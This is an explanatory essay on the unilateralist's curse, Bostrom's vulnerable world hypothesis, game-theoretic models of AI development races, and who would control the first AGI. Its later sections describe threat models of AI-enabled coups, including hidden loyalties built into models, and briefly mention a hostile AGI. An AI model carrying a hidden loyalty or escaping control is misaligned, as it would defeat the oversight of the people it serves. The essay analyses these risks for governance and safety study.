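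The split answers in Prague look like a small case of the unilateralist's curse, since one of the five panellists, Siegelmann, wanted to publish at once. If each panellist had been a separate discoverer, Siegelmann would have decided for the others. But Siegelmann answered before the questioner ruled out any good use. After that, the value of release was negative by assumption, so the panellists could no longer misjudge it. The curse is a problem for real scientists because they have to estimate the harm.

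One in five is also close to the model's 16%, but this is a coincidence. Even if the panel had been a random sample of experts, which it was not, a result of one in five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. And the model treats all disagreement as error about a single true value, but someone who values openness for its own sake may agree with everyone else about the likely harm and still publish.

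### Talking, discounting and deferring

The simplest remedy is for the parties to share their evidence before anyone acts. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the parties may not know who the others are, and that people often still disagree after a thorough discussion. A scientist with a dangerous discovery faces a further problem, because consulting another laboratory properly means telling it what there is to discover.

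A party can also correct for the curse on its own, by considering what would have to be true for its decision to matter. Suppose five researchers each judge whether a risky paper would do good. Such papers are good or bad equally often, and each researcher is right 75% of the time. One of them concludes that the paper is good. Her choice changes the outcome only if the other four stay silent, which, if they are following their own judgement, means they all think the paper is bad. With one verdict in favour and four against, the chance that the paper is good is only 1 in 28, so she should stay silent too.

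*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* sets out this argument and explains why it is incomplete. If all five researchers reason this way, they stay silent whatever they think, so their silence is no longer evidence of anything. Each would then do better to follow her own judgement again. In one stable solution, a researcher who favours publishing does so only some of the time. With 15 researchers who are right 75% of the time and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, that is about 15% of the time.

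On these figures, a bad paper is still published in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if all 15 people follow their own judgment. If the same people decided by majority vote, they would publish it less than 2% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar caution in their own model, where estimates vary continuously. If there are four parties, each should release only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In the example with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance of a wrong release from 50% to about 9%. The rule would rarely prevent a beneficial release, since at least one of the four would still go ahead 94% of the time if the true value were +1.

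They doubt that people can usually do such calculations, so they also propose rules under which each party keeps its own opinion but does not act on it alone. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would return the risk in the example to 16%, however many people there are. A majority vote would cut the risk for five parties from 58% to 3%.

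If a vote is impossible, a party can imagine one and act only if it thinks most of the others would approve. This suits the Prague scientist because it reveals nothing. It works badly if the scientist wrongly assumes that other people share their opinion, as people often do.

The parties can also defer to a common authority, or set one up. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. A national law can bind every laboratory in one country. But if each country makes its own laws, the one with the most favorable view of the release will probably allow it, and the curse then applies to governments instead of laboratories.

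Deciding who should vote is also hard. Researchers who thought AGI was too dangerous to build may never have learned how to build it, so a vote among those who can would exclude them and favour the enthusiasts. A vote among everyone affected would be fairer, but most voters would know little about the machine, and somebody would have to explain the secret to them.

### Objections to conformity

The formula assumes independent errors, but AI researchers read many of the same papers and often share teachers and employers. If they all made the same error, ten parties would carry the same 16% risk as one. With five parties, the risk would be 58% if their errors were independent and about 41% if the correlation between any two errors were 0.5.

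Correlated errors also weaken the remedies. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, so that what looks like a broad consensus reflects only one person's judgement.

The curse reverses when a single party can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. If a proposal's true value is one standard deviation *above* zero and any of five parties can veto it, at least one will wrongly veto it 58% of the time. Giving every laboratory a veto would stop nearly all harmful releases, but also more than half of the mildly good ones. A safety agreement that needs every laboratory's consent has the same weakness, as Szilárd found in 1939.

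Perhaps the most serious objection is that conformity can suppress warnings. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a wider electorate, including the public. That may answer the objection in his case, but it also lets a determined leaker choose whichever electorate would agree.

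Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) discussed this problem more fully in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They admitted that their principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called such implications embarrassing. They also noted that easier cooperation helps groups that are already too powerful. Society may be safer, for example, if the bosses of a criminal cartel keep abandoning each other.

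*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites other people who did good by going against the prevailing view, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would hold them back further. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as is needed to counter the curse.

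Bostrom and colleagues accept that correcting for the unilateralist's curse could do harm where people are already too timid. They think this is less likely in modern science, which rewards originality. Famous cases of successful dissent are also a biased sample, because people remember Semmelweis better than the many dissenters who were wrong.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, narrows the disagreement by asking where the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch any side effects. Armstrong thinks extra caution is necessary for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such protection. He names future AI as an example of all three.

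The Prague scientist also has much less reason to wait until others agree before privately warning a regulator than before publishing the method. A warning that a line of research looks dangerous reveals much less than the method does, and an official who finds the warning mistaken can ignore it.

### How long silence lasts

Even if every discoverer stays silent, somebody else may find the method. Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that ten groups work in the same area and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any year.

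- chance that at least one group finds it in a given year: 1 − 0.95^10 = **40%**
- average wait: 1 ÷ 0.40 = **2.5 years**

This counts the year of the discovery as a whole year. If the discovery can come at any time during the year, the average is closer to two years. On these figures, silence has a 40% chance of lasting less than a year and an 8% chance of lasting more than five.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With only three groups, the average wait is seven years. If a rumour that the AGI exists doubles each group's chance to 10%, ten groups will take about a year and a half. The scientist therefore gains more by keeping the discovery secret than by announcing a decision to withhold it.

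A group that rediscovers the method may also choose to stay silent. Suppose each of the ten groups has a 16% chance of releasing the method once it finds it, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one has released it is about 48% after ten years, and rises towards 82% as the remaining groups make the discovery. Several scientists can therefore delay a release for a long time by staying silent, though one scientist's silence cannot settle the matter.

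Some researchers argue that they may as well publish, because otherwise somebody else will. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom replies that a researcher whose work made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting their time. If the work does bring the discovery forward, holding back delays it. He thinks even a month's delay could matter if a technology stays dangerous until a defence is ready.

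The time is useful only if someone uses it. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. For an obedient AGI, this could mean repairing the systems that attackers would use it against. For a hostile AGI, researchers could look for ways to contain it or to train its successors differently. Two and a half years would be enough for something like the Asilomar guidelines, which took less than a year. It would probably not be enough for a treaty because, as Bostrom notes, a few reluctant countries can hold up an international agreement for decades.

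### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Buying time helps less if no good defence ever arrives. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wise policy.

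Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this alternative history, Szilárd makes the discovery and wants his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, some of the students who lose their places will guess the reason. Somebody will publish the secret in protest, or a scientist abroad will discover it independently. The government could confiscate batteries and glass, but not all of them, so extortionists and people with a grudge would begin to destroy cities.

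Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

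Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

An obedient AGI would resemble easy nukes if anyone could run it at home and use it to make weapons that nobody could stop. A hostile AGI would be closer to another of Bostrom's cases, in which well-meaning people cause a disaster because a technology has a hidden danger. As an example of experts missing such a danger, he cites an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

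If nuclear weapons were easy to make, persuading people to be less destructive would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. He suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause a disaster. Halving the number prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

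Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. He calls it a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

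Surveillance inside each country would not be enough if one government refused to take part or wanted the weapon for itself, so Bostrom also discusses a global authority able to impose rules on every state. He thinks it might be too late to start building either system after the dangerous discovery, because the warning could be as short as a few hours or days.

Bostrom concedes that both systems could be terrible. Surveillance could help a dictator crush any rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for such powers but does not say whether they would be worth having.

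Critics doubt that the reason is as strong as it looks. A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)* objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster seem inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw every ball. Bostrom does not claim that disaster is inevitable, and he says a better metaphor would give the balls textures that provide some warning of their colour before they are drawn.

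In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responds to the claim that technology is already making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He says he has seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that planning around very unlikely extremes will lead to poor policy. The lack of a trend does not rule out the sudden discovery of an easy way to make nuclear weapons. But a world government or universal surveillance would bring its own dangers immediately, so it seems reasonable to ask for more evidence than a thought experiment.

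Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people need not own DNA synthesis machines. Similar measures could work for AGI as long as training one takes many thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors could monitor data centres instead of people's homes. These measures would no longer be enough if somebody found a way to build or run an AGI on an ordinary computer.

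## Whether competition between developers lowers safety

The ten laboratories in the earlier examples do harm only by mistake, because one of them misjudges what a release would do. A laboratory that fears losing to a rival may also take risks that it fully understands.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of how competition between developers could lower safety. Later researchers have extended the model and overturned parts of it.

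### The basic model

Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

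For each team, the possible outcomes have these values:

- its own AI succeeds: 1
- a rival's AI succeeds: 1 − e
- anyone's AI causes a disaster: 0

Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In effect, e is the harm a team sees in losing divided by the harm it sees in a disaster. A team can therefore have a low e because it likes its rivals or because it greatly fears the disaster.

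Suppose there are n teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. No team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are therefore in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. One team now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount d.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by d/m, the chance that the best rival was ahead by less than d. Winning in a rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e) = s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/m.
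- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous by d. This costs it d/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so s × e/m = 1/n, which gives:

s = m/(n × e), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

With m = 1:

- two teams, e = 1: s = 0.5, a **50%** chance of disaster
- five teams, e = 1: s = 0.2, an **80%** chance of disaster
- two teams, e = 0.5: s = 1, **no** chance of disaster

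Both teams in the first case would prefer that both choose complete safety, because each would then win half the time without any disaster, for an expected value of 0.5 instead of the 0.25 they end up with. But if one team cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 60% and its expected value to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until s reaches 0.5, where a further cut would no longer raise a team's expected value.

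A larger m means skill matters more than risk-taking. With m = 2, two bitter rivals choose complete safety, because skimping is so unlikely to change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change m, since it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research where recklessness brings little advantage. They see more hope in lowering e through trust and shared projects, and in persuading teams to merge.

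### Knowing how close the rivals are

It may seem strange that a team would not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. They also worked out what happens when teams know more. With m = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
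|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. For example, if two teams with e = 1 know each other's capability and one leads by 0.1, the leader can't safely choose a safety level of 0.3, because the other team could choose 0.19 and win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that was 0.8 ahead could choose a safety level of 0.8. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams choose low safety levels, which is dangerous when every team is weak.

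A scientist who announced an AGI would help rival laboratories judge how far behind they were. A laboratory five years behind might give up, but one only a month behind would have a strong reason to skip its safety tests.

The result depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a lead of 0.1 might give a state a 52% or a 99% chance of winning, depending on how decisive small leads are. The paper finds that the race is less risky when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each state knows only its own, except where small leads are highly decisive. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and this outweighs the harm when others discover that they are close. The paper quotes Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing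 for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

The teams in these models also choose their safety only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to abandon a slow pace that both had been keeping.

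Secrecy is a poor general remedy. It may keep rivals from learning how close the race is, but it also keeps them from checking whether the others have slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

### More firms, and firms that cannot gain by leaving

The original model has no budgets, but in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

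When more than a certain number of firms compete, each would expect to lose by achieving AGI, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that leaves the race still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every firm hurts each of them less than slowing down alone would.

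Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting firms' resources, for example by restricting access to computing power, doesn't always improve safety. With few firms in the race, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer, because some of the extra money goes into safety. With many firms, extra resources can make it less safe.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead a firm to delay its product to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. They expect a race to the bottom where being first brings a large advantage, and they think it more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

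A developer without rivals could still go too fast, because firms discount the future and other people bear part of the hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these two causes from the effect of competition. Merging every laboratory into one would remove the competition but leave the other two causes in place.

### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a rule against cutting corners would help. In their model, developers race over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy has been working best. Cutting corners makes a developer faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

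Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If everybody is careless, rewards come 1.5 times as quickly, but each developer keeps them only if it avoids the setback. Universal carelessness is therefore better for the developers as long as 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which means a risk below 33%. But a careless developer also takes the whole prize from a careful one instead of sharing it, so carelessness goes on spreading until the risk reaches 78%. When the prize is near, there are three zones:

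- below 33%, developers cut corners and are better off for it
- from 33% to 78%, they would all do better being careful, but carelessness spreads
- above 78%, they are careful without being told

For a speed advantage of v, the boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). Regulation helps between them, has no effect above them, and does harm below them by slowing developers for too little benefit. When the prize is far off, careful strategies spread more easily, and in some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage *more* risk-taking.

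This is a good argument against assuming that every rule helps, but it applies poorly to AGI. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average gains. Their results hold when the damage falls on the racers, but a catastrophe from AGI would mostly hurt people who were not racing. A developer might reasonably accept a 20% risk of losing its investment in order to move faster, but few members of the public would accept a 20% risk of death for the same speed.

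### When rivals restrain themselves

A large enough shared danger can make restraint profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both hold development to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by holding back once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. They may still race, because over some range of risks each firm will do what it expects the other to do. Below that range both firms race, and above it both hold back. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint.

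Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. In a version much simpler than theirs, winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

- If both states pause, each later has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
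- A state that breaks the pause is certain to get there first, worth 0.85 − 0.15C.

A state gains by breaking the pause only if C is below about 2.3, so a state that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good should keep to the pause. But if the other state is already racing, pausing leaves the 15% danger in place and gives up any chance of winning, so racing is the better choice however large C is. Dziuda makes the same point about firms.

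Roussel and colleagues call this situation a world of Trust, because each side wants to pause but fears being the only one to do so. They describe three other situations. In the first, both states race because they fear losing the race more than catastrophe, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In the second, both pause because the expected harm from catastrophe is high enough. In the third, a clear leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

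They think there is limited room for a moratorium, but that it may be growing as more people fear a loss of control. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. This affiliation might influence their reading of public opinion, though it does not affect their mathematics.

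### How people behave in a laboratory race

Nearly all of this work assumes that the players calculate well or copy those who do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people instead. They paired participants to play a race of at least five rounds. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

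The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The more interesting results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han decided on afterwards, using the choices of 338 players. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. The paper's title is based on this second finding, but the evidence for it is weaker. The effect was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and not significant when it did not.

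The players risked only their own winnings, and a company's board may behave differently from a volunteer in an experiment. Still, the copying matters for policy because it suggests that one reckless competitor can make others reckless, and that a careful one may have some influence too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

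### The competition before the Prague conference

GoodAI had asked the public for solutions to the AI race several months before the panel in Prague. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the competition ran from January to May 2018 and addressed the risks that developers might neglect safety to finish sooner and that a small group might keep the benefits of AI for itself. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* reports 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. Five judges scored the anonymous entries for impact, feasibility, acceptance by the parties involved, ethical integrity and novelty.

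Three entries won $3,000 each:

- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified *global* solutions, which would keep every AI on Earth from becoming dangerous, as opposed to making one system safe. The main types are a ban on AGI, a single AI that prevents others, many AIs that police each other, and a merging of people with AI.
- Ehrik Aldana, in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), related cooperation between states to the benefits and harms they expect from AI, their capacity to build it, and how they would divide the gains.
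- Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelance developer of AGI modelled on biology, proposed ways to reduce the problems of the race.

Three more entries won $2,000 each. Gordon Worley wanted AGI developers to set up an organisation to regulate themselves. Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. David Klimek submitted a framework for managing the risks.

A ban would remove the teams from the race model, and a guild could stop them from cutting safety to get ahead, if enough engineers joined. Turchin's global solutions address the problem that one discoverer's restraint does not bind anyone else. But a ban needs an enforcer, and an AI strong enough to prevent all others would itself be extremely dangerous if hostile.

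Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, described the round as a first stage meant to collect ideas as varied as possible. The judges concluded that no entry offered a complete and robust solution. GoodAI expected the next round to focus on testing how robust the proposals were.

Roman Yampolskiy, one of the judges, had recently co-written *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), which suggested that countries build the world's first and only AGI together, under a special agency of the United Nations. It used the International Space Station as an example. In the race model, a single project would have no reason to skimp on safety because it would have no rival to beat. But the Americans and Russians agreed to build the station together only after the Cold War had ended, when neither had much to lose by sharing it.

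### Whether talk of a race creates one

In the race model, safety falls when teams believe that a rival is close or that losing would be terrible, even if they are wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build many more missiles.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who told the Prague scientist not to publish, had raised this problem earlier that year in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). The paper argues that talk of a race is a danger in addition to a race itself. Both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask what researchers can do about this, and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the American think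 tank CNAS, likewise argues that falling behind is less dangerous to countries than the rush that a supposed race provokes.

American officials have since used the race as a reason to accept more risk. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as saying that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Someone who believes this either has a high e or thinks a disaster is unlikely. Senator Ted Cruz has cited competition with China to argue against burdening AI developers with rules.

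It is hard to tell how much rhetoric contributes to the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China's announcement that it wants to lead. A government that stopped using the word "race" would still see its rivals' spending. But politicians who describe the competition as a fight for survival raise e, the enmity between competitors, without changing the technology, and they could stop doing this more easily than they could change the other causes of the race.

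### Whether slowing down helps the less careful

The most common argument against restraint is that a careful developer who slows down lets a careless one win. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Lawfare reports that Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, said that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

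This argument can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory has a 70% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, while its careless rival has a 30% chance of causing one if it wins. If the careful laboratory slows down, its 5% risk drops to 2%, but its chance of winning falls to 40%.

- nobody slows down: (70% × 5%) + (30% × 30%) = **12.5%**
- the careful laboratory slows down alone: (40% × 2%) + (60% × 30%) = **18.8%**
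- it slows down, and the rival relaxes enough to halve its own risk: (40% × 2%) + (60% × 15%) = **9.8%**

The outcome depends on how the rival responds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that competitors will slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution, and the copying in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment suggests the same. A rival that sees a pause as its chance to overtake will speed up instead, like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model. With these figures, the slowdown reduces the danger only if the rival's risk falls below about 19.5%.

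The argument is strongest between close competitors, because a laboratory two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first. It also assumes that the developer making it is more careful than its rivals. Each developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, they will all race.

Racing has drawbacks even if a careful developer wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition weakens a developer's ability to stop when its systems become more capable than it can safely handle. Faster progress also leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy that hinders public debate.

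A leader has choices besides racing and stopping alone. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal between competing states in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without an enforcer because each side would lose something it values by breaking it.

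## Who would control the first AGI

In the race model, a race ends well if the winner's AI causes no disaster. The winner would then be the only one with a machine that obeys every order, and everyone else would have to live with the consequences of the winner's orders.

### What an obedient AGI would give its holder

People in power have always needed other people's help, and the helpers can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed within three days, partly because some commanders would not storm the Russian parliament.

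An AGI that could plan operations, read intercepted messages and run government offices would reduce the number of people who have to agree. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power:

- A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the head of state and not to the law.
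- Someone inside an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into its models, and the models keep it when the army or the civil service starts using them.
- A few people have sole use of the strongest systems and can out-plan or out-hack anyone who might stop them.

All of these depend on alignment working reasonably well, since a coup leader can't rely on an AI that may turn against him. They also depend on how much of the work is physical, because a government that has automated its offices but not its army still has to persuade soldiers to cooperate.

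Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can think and act far more effectively than the others. Someone with secret access to a leading system might, for example, use it to persuade a few key decision-makers. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

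The economic advantage could also be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run enough AI to do the work of at least millions of them, while leading developers now employ thousands. A company with such a workforce could enter almost any business that depends on thinking and spend the profits on chips to run more copies of the AI.

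However, if a competitor sold an equally good AGI a month later, prices would fall and customers would get much of the benefit. A rival state with its own AGI could also defend itself. The holder's power therefore depends heavily on how long it stays ahead.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, gave the best-known reason to expect the lead to grow. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, goes as follows:

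1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

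The conclusion in step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good implicitly assumes the process repeats, with one AI creating a second, which creates a third. Even if it does repeat, the outcome depends on how long each round takes.

- If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months. This never exceeds **24 months**, however many rounds there are.
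- If every round takes 12 months, there is one new generation a year and no explosion.
- If each round takes a quarter longer than the one before, because the easy improvements go first, the tenth round alone takes **more than seven years**.

Physical limits would stop the halving at some point. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean something less extreme, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

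Even this weaker version would turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose two laboratories advance at the same pace and one is six months ahead. If the leader's AI then makes its research ten times faster, the follower will still need six months to reach the point where the speed-up began. In that time the leader will make progress that would have taken five years at the old pace, putting it five years ahead. A two-week lead would grow to about five months.

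These figures are based on a sudden speed-up and a follower that cannot copy the leader. In practice, the follower might hire away the leader's staff, steal the model's weights or train on its outputs. Training on the outputs is possible only if the leader lets outsiders use the model.

### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's "unquestionably". They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any additional people or chips. In the simplest version of their model that includes AI's own contribution, the answer depends on this sum:

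strength of feedback = a + (b × c)

Each letter gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements.
- b is the effect of better algorithms on what AI systems can do.
- c is the effect of more capable AI systems on the rate of improvement.

Progress accelerates by itself if the sum is above 1, and its growth rate falls over time if the sum is below 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a is 0.4 and b is 0.5. If c is 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the growth rate gradually falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. That acceleration might not last, because a shortage of chips for experiments could lower c again, and a shortage of good data could lower b.

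Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the industry is to AI progress that sustains its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a single scale of ability, and estimate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough calculation from the gains that engineers report gives about 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9% and by about 4 at 15%. They warn that the data are poor and that the gain per point has been rising.

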